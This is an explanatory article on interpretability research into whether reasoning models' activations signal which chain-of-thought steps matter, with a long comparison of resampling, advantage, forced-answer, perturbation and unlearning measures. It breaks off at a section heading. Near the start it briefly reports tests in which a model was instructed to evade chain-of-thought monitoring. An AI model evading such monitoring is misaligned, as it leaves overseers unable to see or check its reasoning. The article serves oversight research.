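# How Language Models Encode the Importance of Reasoning Steps in Their Activations

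## What it means for a model to encode the importance of a step

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work before it answers a question. This work is called the reasoning chain, or chain of thought, and it often runs to a hundred sentences or more. Some of those sentences determine the answer, while others repeat earlier ones or describe a check that changes nothing. A model *encodes* the importance of steps if the numbers it computes while processing them differ systematically between steps that affect the answer and steps that do not. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) reports such a difference in five open models.

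People read reasoning chains to learn how a model reached its answer, and developers use automated monitors to do the same. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, based largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. It also calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain, and the model's activations are an obvious thing to examine.

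### Chains and steps

One of the problems in the Nikankin study concerns a boy called Chandler, who wants a $500 bicycle. He gets $50, $35 and $15 for his birthday and earns $16 a week from a paper route. How many weeks must he work? A 7-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek family answered with a rambling chain that boils down to this:

1. The birthday money is 50 + 35 + 15 = 100.
2. He still needs 500 − 100 = 400.
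3. 400 divided by 16 is 25.
4. Let me check that division.
5. 16 times 25 is 400, so the answer is 25 weeks.

Intuitively, line 2 is important because it computes a quantity that line 3 depends on. Line 4 is removable because it computes nothing, and the remaining lines still lead to 25 without it.

This intuition soon becomes unreliable. If line 3 had contained a mistake, "let me check" might have been the start of the correction. The real chain also states the $400 figure several times, so deleting any one mention would probably do no harm. Importance therefore always depends on a stated measure. The Nikankin study uses removability, meaning whether the model can still reach the correct answer without the step.

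A *step* is one unit of the chain, usually a sentence or a paragraph. Nikankin and colleagues split the text at blank lines and wherever a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark is followed by a space or a new line. This method is crude, so "So include." counts as a step in their data, just as a full line of algebra does.

A *lexical cue* is a word or phrase that predicts a step's label. For example, "wait", "hold on" and "let me check" might predict that a step is removable. Such predictions can be wrong, as when one step in the Nikankin data opens with "Wait" but goes on to establish that 8² + 15² = 17², and the removal procedure marked it as important.

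### From text to activations

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's hidden size, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately.

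Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, write the arithmetic as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$, and $h_0$ for the vectors that enter the first layer. Unrolling the recursion gives a plain sum:

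$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

This running total is the *residual stream*. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that the name reflects how each layer adds to its input. Whatever a component adds at layer 5 is still a term in the sum at layer 20, unless something in between adds its opposite. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) likewise concludes that because the contributions add up, any component can influence any later one, however many layers lie between them.

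The *activations* of a step are the residual-stream vectors at the step's tokens, at every layer. For a step of *S* tokens in a model with *L* layers and hidden size *d*, they form an array of size $S \times L \times d$. With 28 layers and a hidden size of 3,584, which are typical for a model with 7 billion parameters, a 20-token step has about two million activation values. Nikankin and colleagues average over the tokens to make steps of different lengths comparable, which leaves $L \times d$ numbers per step, or about 100,000 at these dimensions.

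Attention in these models runs only backwards, so a step's activations depend only on the question, the earlier steps and the step itself. But a step's importance depends partly on what comes next, such as whether later steps build on it. If the activations carry a signal of importance, that signal must be something like a forecast.

### Directions and probes

A hundred thousand numbers tell a human reader nothing, so researchers look for simple summaries. The simplest is a *direction*: a fixed list of weights *w*, one for each activation value. Multiplying each value by its weight and adding up the results gives a single number, the projection of the activation onto the direction:

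$$w^\top h = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d$$

If activations had three values instead of thousands, projecting the activation (3, 1, 5) onto the direction (1, −2, 0) would give 3 − 2 + 0 = 1. The third value doesn't affect the projection. A direction picks out one aspect of the activations and ignores the rest. Much work on model internals rests on the hypothesis that many concepts correspond to directions, so that the projection roughly measures how strongly a concept is present. Barez and colleagues report considerable evidence for a weak version of this hypothesis, in which some concepts correspond to directions, but also a fair number of counterexamples to the strong version, in which all concepts do.

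How does one find a direction for importance? Usually by training a probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines a probe as a classifier that maps a model's intermediate representations to some property of interest. The original model stays as it is; only the probe learns, from examples with known labels. For a yes-or-no label such as important or removable, a *linear probe* is a direction plus an offset:

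$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *p* is the estimated probability that the step is important. Training sets the values of *w* and *b*.

An *MLP probe* puts a small nonlinear layer in between:

$$p = \sigma\left(v^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + c) + b\right), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

Each row of the matrix *W* is a separate direction, and the standard probe in the Nikankin study has 128 of them. The probe projects the activation onto each direction, sets negative results to zero and combines the rest. This allows an MLP probe to separate cases that no single weighted sum can. For example, a step might be important when two projections have the same sign and removable when their signs differ.

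An MLP probe's flexibility makes its success harder to interpret. A linear probe succeeds only when the property is fairly easy to read from the activations. An MLP probe can also succeed when the property is encoded in a more complicated form, or by computing the property from other information in the activations. Belinkov describes experiments by Hewitt and Liang in which nonlinear probes also did comparatively well on randomly assigned labels, which they could only have done by memorising them.

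### Three claims that travel together

The abstract of the Nikankin paper makes three claims about importance within a few sentences of one another:

1. One can read importance from the activations.
2. One cannot read it, or not nearly so well, from the wording.
3. The signal is spread out inside the model.

Each could be true while the others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Showing that importance is readable from activations requires labelled steps and a probe that beats guessing on steps it has not seen. The main probes of Nikankin and colleagues are right at least 80% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. This shows that the information can be extracted, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues warn that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, so a probe alone cannot justify the word "know"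 in the title of Nikankin and colleagues' paper.

A probe could also score well by detecting phrases such as "let me check" rather than the importance of a step, because activations carry information about the words. Probes that detect harmful requests seem to have a similar problem. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), one such probe on Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model, scored 99.6% on requests from the collection it had trained on but 29.5% on HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests. The score of a probe that had learned to detect harmfulness itself should not drop that far. To test whether the probes had learned surface patterns, the study compared them with a Naive Bayes classifier that only counts short runs of words. Similar scores would suggest that they had.

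The claim about wording has a further wrinkle. A model computes its activations from the text. Give someone the full text and the model's weights, and they can reproduce every activation exactly. In the terms of information theory, if *z* is the label, *x* the question and chain up to the end of the step, and *h* the activations computed from *x*, then

$$I(z; h) \le I(z; x)$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. So when Nikankin and colleagues write that activations "contain more information than tokens", the statement cannot be literally true of the whole text. It can be true of *usable* information, meaning what a given kind of reader manages to extract. A word-counting classifier or another language model may fail to get from the text what a small probe gets from the activations. That would be a real and useful finding, but it is a finding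 about those readers, and a better reader of text could overturn it. (In the extreme case the better reader contains a copy of the reasoning model with the probe attached.)

The sentence "So 4x = 16y − 25" looks the same whether or not the rest of the solution depends on it, so no one should expect to judge its importance from that sentence alone. If a probe with access to the earlier steps beats a classifier that sees only that sentence, part of the gap may come from the added context.

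The spread of the signal does not show whether it reflects a step's wording. The input vectors in $h_0$ stay in the residual stream as a term of the sum, so whether a step contains the word "wait" may well be readable at many layers.

### Three senses of "spread out"

The phrase itself covers three different things.

*Spread over layers* means that one can read the signal at many depths of the model, and perhaps read it better by pooling them. *Spread over token positions* means the same for the tokens of a step, from first to last. At the first token, the model has processed the earlier chain but none of the words that follow, while at the last token it has processed the whole step. *Spread over directions* means that at a given layer and position, no single projection captures the signal, so one needs several independent directions to recover it.

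Nikankin and colleagues call importance "distributed", meaning that it is spread across layers and token positions. They trained separate probes on single layers, at the first, middle and last tokens and on the average over tokens. The single-layer probes performed about equally well, but none matched the probe that used everything. The experiment does not measure how many directions encode importance.

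A toy case shows why the difference matters. Suppose some component in layer 3 adds a fixed vector *v*, of length 1, to the residual stream when a step is important, and subtracts *v* when it is removable. Nothing later cancels it. The projection onto *v* at every layer from 3 upwards is then

$$v^\top h_\ell = a + \varepsilon_\ell$$

where *a* is +1 or −1 and $\varepsilon_\ell$ is whatever else happens to lie along *v* at that layer. A probe on layer 3 works, and so does one on layer 10 or layer 25. The signal is about as widespread over layers as it could be, and there is exactly one direction in the whole story. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) relies on the same property of the stream when it treats a direction found at one layer as a direction in the stream as a whole.

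Pooling the layers can help even here. If the errors $\varepsilon_\ell$ were independent with variance $s^2$, averaging over *L* layers would cut the variance to $s^2/L$. In a real model the reduction would be smaller, because each layer's vector contains the sum of all the earlier updates and the errors are therefore strongly correlated. A pooled probe could still beat every single-layer probe without any second direction.

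Real models need not be this neat. The best direction may drift from layer to layer, which still leaves one direction in each. A probe built for that situation gives every layer its own weights and adds up the projections:

$$p = \sigma\left(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell^\top h_\ell + b\right)$$

Nikankin and colleagues tried this version among their alternatives. Across their five models and two problem sets, it scored at most five percentage points below the standard MLP probe, and in one case it scored higher. One direction per layer therefore captures most of what the MLP probe detects, but this doesn't show that there is only one such direction. Barez and colleagues make the same point about refusal. Researchers found a single direction that steers a model towards or away from declining a request, but that direction need not be the only way, or the complete way, in which the model represents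 refusal.

Conversely, importance could be confined to a small part of the array and still take more than one direction to read. For example, a model might represent "introduces a new quantity" along one direction and "states something the problem asked for" along another, with both present only at the last token of the step and in a few middle layers.

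## Choosing a measure of how much a step matters

A probe learns to predict its labels, so researchers have to decide what makes a step important before training one. Nikankin and colleagues chose removability, a yes-or-no test that deletes a step but keeps the later ones.

Other groups cut the chain short, change its numbers, have the model rewrite it from a given point, or retrain the model until it no longer produces a given step. Their results often differ, even on which kinds of sentence matter.

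### Resampling the rest of the chain

Language models usually pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so a model that restarts from the middle of a chain will write something different each time. A *rollout* is one such continuation, run through to a final answer. If 100 rollouts that start just after a step give different answers from 100 that start just before it, the step affected the answer.

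Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied this idea to a 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek family. They picked ten maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. Let $Y$ be the final answer of a rollout that keeps sentence $S_i$, and $Y'$ the answer of a rollout in which the model writes a fresh sentence $T_i$ in its place. *Resampling importance* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of answers:

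$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[p(Y')\,\|\,p(Y)\right] = \sum_y p(Y'=y)\,\log\frac{p(Y'=y)}{p(Y=y)}$$

This is zero when the distributions match and grows as they move apart.

The trouble is that the fresh sentence often means the same as the old one. If the model was almost certain to write "500 − 100 = 400" at that point, most rollouts that supposedly lack the sentence contain it anyway. Bogdan and colleagues therefore prefer *counterfactual importance*, which counts only the rollouts whose new sentence differs in meaning from the original:

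$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[p(Y' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(Y)\right]$$

A small separate model turns each sentence into a vector. Two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their vectors, a measure of how closely they point the same way, is below 0.8. This threshold is the median similarity for pairs of original and resampled sentences in the paper's data, and it has no deeper justification.

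By this measure, sentences that state a plan or express doubt matter more than sentences that recall a fact or do a calculation. The same pattern appeared in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The scores become unreliable, though, when the model rarely writes anything different, and Bogdan and colleagues warn of this when fewer than about ten rollouts remain after filtering.

### Advantage

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, object that a KL divergence doesn't show whether a step makes the correct answer more or less likely. If half of the rollouts on the bicycle problem end in 25 weeks and half in 27 before some step, the step scores about 0.51 whether it raises the share of 25 to 90% or lowers it to 10%. The divergence can also rise when only the shares of the wrong answers change. If the correct answer stays at 60% while two wrong ones go from 30%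 and 10% to 10% and 30%, the score is 0.22.

Their alternative comes from reinforcement learning. Fix a target answer. Let $V(s)$ be the probability that the model reaches the target from $s$, the question plus the chain so far, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the same probability once the chain also contains step $a$. The *advantage* of the step is the difference:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The target can be the correct answer or the answer that the original chain gave. Du and colleagues mostly use the original answer, because they want to explain what the model did, including its mistakes. Across the same chains, they found 7,563 important steps with the original answer as the target and 3,600 with the correct answer.

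Du and colleagues open with a chain of reasoning on a competition geometry problem. In one step, the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup and proposes to check again. Some 85 steps later, it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. The first step did not change the probability of the eventual answer. The second uncovered a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42. Du and colleagues present the two steps as indistinguishable on the page. That slightly overstates the case, since the second step names a specific place where the error might be, but few readers would guess from the text that the effects differ by 42 percentage points.

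Measuring advantage takes some care. Du and colleagues ran 50 rollouts from every position in the chain, and with samples of that size a comparison of two neighbouring positions reliably detects only differences of about 0.28 or more. To detect a difference of 0.1 they would have needed about 392 rollouts per position. They assumed instead that the probability stays flat for stretches of the chain and jumps at a few steps, and they searched for the division into flat segments that minimises

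$$\sum_{\text{segments}} -\left[K\log\hat p + (N-K)\log(1-\hat p)\right] \;+\; \lambda \times (\text{number of jumps})$$

Here *K* of the *N* rollouts in a segment reach the target, $\hat p$ is *K*/*N*, and the penalty λ discourages spurious jumps. This method is called *changepoint detection*. A flat segment of 25 steps pools 1,250 rollouts, enough to reveal a much smaller change. Du and colleagues then called a step *consequential* if the jump had at least a 95% probability of exceeding 0.1 and the data tied the jump to that one step. Of 17,310 detected jumps, 7,563 met both criteria.

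The labels are stable. Du and colleagues selected steps using half of the rollouts, and 97–99% of those steps passed again on the other half. The rate was 10–36% for steps chosen by comparing neighbouring positions. The method handles gradual change poorly. In simulations where the probability climbed steadily over five steps, it still labelled a single step consequential 81% of the time. Du and colleagues estimate that such climbs occur in 4% to 13% of their chains, most often when the model reasons at length.

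### Necessary steps with no advantage

Suppose a capable model evaluates "(true or false) and true" by working out the bracket first, then the rest. The bracket is logically necessary, because a model that got it wrong would probably get the whole expression wrong. But this model reaches the right answer every time from any point in the chain, so *V* and *Q* are both 1 throughout, and every step has an advantage of exactly zero.

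Du and colleagues, who use a similar Boolean case, don't consider this result a flaw. Zero advantage correctly indicates that the step gave no new information about the model's final answer. This is a coherent notion of importance, but most people mean something else when they call a step important. By the same reasoning, the line that calculates Chandler's missing $400 is unimportant for any model that always gets it right.

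Advantage therefore depends heavily on how much doubt remains about the answer. Fewer chains contain a consequential step on easy problem sets than on hard ones. In another experiment, Du and colleagues gave a small Qwen model 100 accounts of personal disputes and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its chains contained a consequential step. When the prompt mentioned an expert who sided with the writer, that fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time. The chains were nearly as long as before, but the hint had usually settled the answer before the reasoning began.

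A short derivation connects advantage to counterfactual importance. Let π be the probability that the model writes step *a* at this point, and $\bar Q$ the average chance of reaching the target after any other step. Since the model writes either *a* or something else,

$$V = \pi Q + (1-\pi)\bar Q \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q - \bar Q = \frac{A}{1-\pi}$$

If the model writes the step 90% of the time and then succeeds with probability 0.8, but succeeds with probability 0.3 after an alternative, then *V* is 0.75 and the advantage is 0.05, too small for Du and colleagues to call the step consequential. Yet the gap between the step and its alternatives is 0.5, which is large. Only about ten of 100 rollouts would contain an alternative, so counterfactual scores are noisy in the cases where they would be most informative. In the limiting Boolean case, where the model always writes the step, the formula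 becomes 0/0 because no rollout contains an alternative.

### Cutting the chain short

Thousands of rollouts are expensive. A cheaper approach is to stop the chain after each step, append a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and see how confident the model is in what comes next. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this with three open models on four sets of problems in mathematics, logic and science. If $X_i$ is the question, the first *i* sentences and the phrase that forces an answer, their confidence score is the probability of the likeliest answer token *y*, and each sentence's contribution is the change in that score:

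$$p_i = \max_y P(y \mid X_i), \qquad \Delta_i = p_i - p_{i-1}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i \Delta_i$$

One sentence in a chain tends to raise confidence much more than any other. In 3,119 chains that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b wrote for competition problems, the largest jump in confidence was a median of 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest jump, $i^*$, the *commitment boundary*. A Gemma model typically reached it after 13–23% of the chain's tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

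Scalena and colleagues tested whether the text after the boundary affects the answer. They took chains that gpt-oss-20b had written for AIME 2025, a harder maths contest, and added small random offsets to some of the numbers. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and corrupted 20% of its numbers, 61% of the answers stayed the same. When they kept the whole chain and corrupted 20% of the numbers after the boundary, 95% stayed the same. At 50% corruption, the figures were 27% and 72%. They conclude that the later steps are *epiphenomenal*, meaning that they have little or no influence on the answer.

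This comparison is somewhat biased toward their conclusion. When the later numbers were corrupted, the model could still read an intact earlier passage that had already proved sufficient for the answer, but when the earlier numbers were corrupted, it had no later text in which to detect or repair the damage. If corrupting half of the later numbers changes more than a quarter of the answers, the model is clearly reading that text. The experiment does show that the passage up to the boundary is sufficient for the answer, and that corrupting it does more harm than corrupting the later text.

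Scalena and colleagues also found the boundary only in selected chains. They dropped every chain whose question the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and every chain that raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. There may be no boundary on easier questions. Since $p_i$ is confidence in *any* answer, a sentence that leads the model to a confident wrong guess can score as highly as one that leads to the right answer.

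Bogdan and colleagues also tried forced answers and found a deeper problem, which is that they can miss the importance of a decision the model has not yet carried out. One of their questions asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's initial reasoning pointed to 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. In sentence 13 the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and rollouts from that point were far more accurate than earlier ones. Forced answers were no more accurate at that point, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

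The same pattern held across their data. Calculations scored highest with forced answers, while plans and doubts scored highest on counterfactual importance. The commitment boundary may well inherit the bias toward calculations, and mark the line where a calculation produces the answer instead of the earlier decision to calculate.

### Changing the numbers in a step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, also force early answers, but they compare the original step with a copy whose numbers are slightly changed. In a post on the forum LessWrong, they explain why one such comparison is not enough. Some steps work jointly, so altering any of them spoils the answer. Others duplicate each other, as when a check confirms an earlier result, and the model can still reach the answer if only one is altered. The check would then wrongly appear useless in a test that altered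 nothing else.

They therefore test each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact (*C*) and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well (*C′*). With *s* for the step, *s′* for its altered copy and *y\** for the answer the model gives after the full chain, the two effects and the combined *True-Thinking Score* are

$$N = P(y^*\mid C,s) - P(y^*\mid C,s'), \qquad S = P(y^*\mid C',s) - P(y^*\mid C',s')$$

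$$\mathrm{TTS} = \tfrac12\left(|N| + |S|\right)$$

*N* measures whether the step is necessary and *S* whether it is sufficient.

Take the last line of the bicycle chain, which checks that 16 times 25 is 400. Suppose that with the earlier lines intact, spoiling this check lowers the probability of "25 weeks" from 0.97 to 0.95. *N* is 0.02, and the line looks like decoration. Now suppose the earlier lines contain wrong numbers. With a correct check the model says 25 with probability 0.80, and with a spoiled one with probability 0.10. *S* is 0.70 and the combined score is 0.36. (These numbers are invented, but Zhao and colleagues did find that the two effects often differ for the same step.)

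Many steps score close to zero. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and almost 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Zhao and colleagues call these steps *decorative*. I am wary of that word because the model is forced to answer immediately after the step, so a plan that becomes useful ten sentences later will look decorative too. Offsetting the numbers in a step also measures only what those numbers contribute, and a plan may contain no numbers.

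The score is related to whether steps can be removed, at least when many steps are removed at once. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of Nemotron3-Super-120B's accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

### Making the model forget a step

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues that any edit to the text can make an important step look unimportant. The model may repair the damage if it rewrites the later steps, and if those steps are kept, they may still contain the information that the edit removed.

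Their solution is to edit the model. For each step they train a separate copy that has become unlikely to write that step after the same earlier text, while a second term in the training objective holds its predictions on other chains close to the original's. They then compare how confident the two models are in the same answer:

$$c_n = \left|\,\ell_{\text{original}}(a_n\mid h_n) - \ell_{\text{edited}}(a_n\mid h_n)\,\right|$$

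Here $h_n$ is the question and all steps before step *n*, $a_n$ is the answer the original model gives when forced to stop there, and ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. This difference is the *interventional step credit*.

The formula does not include step *n* itself. Li and colleagues assume that a model about to write a step has already anticipated it internally, and they measure whether the model's current answer depends on that anticipation. This could reveal the value of preparatory steps that have not yet improved the answer. But an insight the model had not anticipated would probably get a low score, even if it had a large effect once written.

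The training may also damage more than its target. Li and colleagues checked 25 unrelated problems and found similar accuracy whether the forgotten step had high or low credit, so general damage does not explain the difference between the groups. Damage to closely related knowledge might explain it, since a model trained not to write "16 times 25 is 400" may become worse at the same multiplication wherever it occurs in the problem. A deletion test supports the measure. When Li and colleagues deleted low-credit steps from 50 correct chains, accuracy stayed higher than when they chose which steps to delete by how much attention each step received or how uncertain the model was while writing it.

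### Costs and disagreements

The chains in Bogdan and colleagues' study averaged 144 sentences. For a chain of that length, the studies' own settings imply roughly the following work:

| Measure | Study | Work for one chain of 144 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual importance | Bogdan and colleagues | 14,500 full rollouts |
| Advantage | Du and colleagues | 7,250 full rollouts |
| Confidence change | Scalena and colleagues | 145 short forced answers |
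| Number perturbation | Zhao and colleagues | 580 short forced answers |
| Interventional step credit | Li and colleagues | 144 separately trained copies of the model |

Forced answers are appealing for labeling thousands of chains because they take little compute, but they tend to miss plans. Li and colleagues instead scored 1,000 chains per model and trained a separate predictor to reproduce the scores.

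Few studies have compared measures directly. Bogdan and colleagues estimated how strongly each sentence affects each later one, once by resampling and once by blocking attention to the earlier sentence. The two sets of estimates had an average rank correlation of only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial because resampling is noisy and blocking attention is meant to isolate direct effects.

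JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz tried several of these methods on a model's court verdicts in a five-day training project, written up on LessWrong. The model reasoned about each of 92 invented criminal cases before declaring the defendant innocent or guilty. In one case, police find 47 grams of cocaine in a man's flat. He says he bought in bulk for his own use, while the prosecution points to drug paraphernalia. Most of the analysis covers the 18 cases in which repeated runs gave a real mix of verdicts.

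JeaniceK and colleagues found that sentences that scored highly on one measure mostly did not score highly on another. They judged this by eye on a few samples, without computing correlations between the measures. They also used a 70-billion-parameter model for resampling but an 8-billion-parameter one for masking sentences, so, as they point out, some of the disagreement may come from the difference between the models. They contrast their result with "high" correlations in *Thought Anchors*, but a correlation of 0.20 is not high, so the two studies conflict less than this contrast suggests.

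The kind of task also seems to matter. In the verdict study, resampling picked out sentences that recall facts of the case, whereas on maths problems it had picked out plans and doubts. When the 8-billion-parameter model was interrupted after each sentence, the balance between "innocent" and "guilty" swung back and forth as it considered each piece of evidence, and in some cases shifted markedly in the last few sentences. That doesn't look much like a single commitment boundary. Each new fact can tip the verdict in an ambiguous case, unlike in a maths problem that one line of calculation can settle.

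The share of steps that count as important depends partly on the definition. In Du and colleagues' main test data, from a small Qwen model with its long reasoning mode switched off, 1.8% of steps are consequential. Li and colleagues label the top 40% of steps as high-credit, a cutoff they chose. Probes trained on the two sets of labels could both be very accurate on their own labels, yet they would classify a large share of the steps differently.

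A probe thus detects importance only as its labels define it. A probe trained on advantage should score the step that evaluates the bracket in "(true or false) and true" as unimportant whenever the model was certain to get it right. A probe trained on removability may have to score the same step as important, and each score would be correct under its own labels.

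## Labelling steps by removing them

The obvious way to test whether a step can be removed is to delete it, leave the rest of the chain unchanged and check whether the model still reaches the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues tried this, along with three other interventions on single steps. In one, they replaced the step with "Let me think...", repeated and padded to the original number of tokens. In another, a second language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, paraphrased the step. In the third, they inserted the step at random places in ten other reasoning chains, averaged its activations over those chains and replaced the original activations with the average. Averaging blurs the influence of the original chain while keeping what the step's words contribute in any context.

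In the vast majority of cases, none of the four interventions meaningfully affected whether the model answered correctly. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, because the model can often find the same information elsewhere in the chain, as with the repeated $400 in the bicycle problem, or work out a missing line from its neighbours. The interventions did change the activations of later steps, and deletion and filler generally changed them more than the other two. But the size of the change did not depend on the type of step in a way that would support a classification.

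Deleting one step at a time would therefore label nearly every step as removable. The alternative is to delete many steps together, until the model needs every step that remains. An "important" step is then one that the model needs *once most of the other steps are gone*, though it could usually do without that step if the rest of the chain were intact.

Nikankin and colleagues delete steps instead of replacing them because replacing dozens at once would require another model to write new text, and that text might itself change the answer.

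### Sufficiency and attainability

Take any selection of steps $\mathcal{T}$ from a chain, in their original order. To test it, Nikankin and colleagues give the model the question *x*, the selected steps and a phrase σ such as "So the answer is", and sample *K* = 5 answers. *Sufficiency* is the share of these that match the correct answer $a^*$:

$$\mathrm{Sufficiency}(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\left[\phi(x \circ \mathcal{T} \circ \sigma) = a^*\right]$$

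Here φ is the model, ∘ joins pieces of text, and the bracket equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

On its own, this measure is easy to satisfy in a useless way. The single sentence "The answer is 25" is perfectly sufficient, because the model only has to copy the number. But a model that needs to reason about a question is unlikely to write that sentence first. *Attainability* measures how likely the selection is as a continuation of the question. It relies on perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$,

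$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

This equals 1 if the model predicts every token with certainty, and it rises as the predictions get worse. Attainability places the selection on a scale between the full chain *o* and an immediate statement of the correct answer:

$$\mathrm{Attainability}(\mathcal{T}) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(\mathcal{T}\mid x) - \mathrm{PPL}(o\mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(\sigma\circ a^*\mid x) - \mathrm{PPL}(o\mid x)}$$

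A selection scores 1 if its perplexity matches the full chain's and 0 if it matches the bare answer's. For example, if the full chain has a perplexity of 2 and the bare answer has a perplexity of 12, a selection with a perplexity of 4 scores 1 − (4 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.8.

Attainability alone would not work either. "Okay, so Chandler wants to buy a mountain bike" is a very likely way to begin, but it brings the model no closer to the answer, 25 weeks.

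The *core subsequence* is the shortest selection that scores at least 0.8 on both measures:

$$\mathcal{T}^* = \arg\min_{\mathcal{T}\subseteq o}|\mathcal{T}| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Sufficiency}(\mathcal{T})\ge 0.8,\;\; \mathrm{Attainability}(\mathcal{T})\ge 0.8$$

On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, Nikankin and colleagues got similar results with attainability thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and clearly larger cores only with 0.99. The threshold may have little effect partly because they first delete sentences that state the answer and only then look for the core, so the copying trick is mostly unavailable. Attainability would then mainly rule out selections so disjointed that the model would be unlikely to write them.

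### Which chains and steps qualify

Most of the data come from HARP, a maths benchmark with six levels of difficulty. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Nikankin and colleagues began with 4,886 HARP problems from levels 1 to 4. (This is inconsistent with the 4,780 problems they give as the size of the whole benchmark.) The model wrote one reasoning chain per problem, always choosing the most likely token.

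Du and colleagues discarded 1,061 chains that had not finished within 8,000 tokens. They removed another 606 because the model didn't need them, counting a chain as necessary only if at least four out of five answers given without reasoning were wrong. They also removed 411 chains that ended in a wrong answer. The labels therefore don't cover steps that lead a model to a wrong answer, but they could include such steps by using the model's original answer as the target.

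Of the 2,808 chains that remained, two thirds failed the last filter, which concerns *shortcut steps*. A step is a shortcut if it meets any of these criteria:

- The model answers correctly at least four times out of five when it sees only the question and this step.
- The step contains the correct answer in the box that marks a final answer.
- It is a stock announcement, with an opening such as "So" or "Therefore", the word "answer" or "result", and a value.

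Nikankin and colleagues delete all shortcut steps and keep a chain only if the remaining steps are still sufficient. This left 938 chains, covering 19% of the problems they started with.

A short chain from their appendix shows how much this filter can remove. The problem asks for the smallest product of two numbers from {−7, −5, −1, 1, 3}. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b begins with several lines about what "smallest" means and whether the two numbers may be the same. It then lists the ten products of two different numbers, lists the five squares, picks out the negative values and gives −21 as the smallest several times.

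The boxed answer at the end is a shortcut, and so is "So answer -21", which occurs twice. "So minimal is -21" contains neither "answer" nor "result", so the wording rule doesn't flag it, but the sampling test should, because the model can copy the number. The list of products is harder to classify. Given the question and that line, the model only has to pick the smallest of ten numbers. If it does so in four of five samples, the line counts as a shortcut and is removed, even though it contains most of the calculation.

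So many chains probably fail because the step that completes a solution usually contains the answer, so the filter tends to delete it. The chain then survives only if the model can complete the solution without that step. About a third of the correct chains survive for each of the three DeepSeek models, compared with 68% for gpt-oss-20b. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the DeepSeek models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters lose nearly the same share.

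Nikankin and colleagues then cut each chain down to its *sufficient prefix*, the shortest opening stretch that meets both thresholds. For DeepSeek-7B on HARP, this is 51% of the chain on average, or roughly 51 of 99 steps. For gpt-oss-20b it is 64%, within the range where Scalena and colleagues located that model's commitment boundary.

Steps after the prefix receive no label, although most of them are presumably removable, because a probe could otherwise score well by recognising checks on a finished answer. If the list of products in the example is kept and the prefix ends there, only the fourteen or so lines before it still need labels. Of these, "Not specified." looks removable, but the line that interprets "smallest" as "most negative" may well be needed.

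### Selecting and pruning steps

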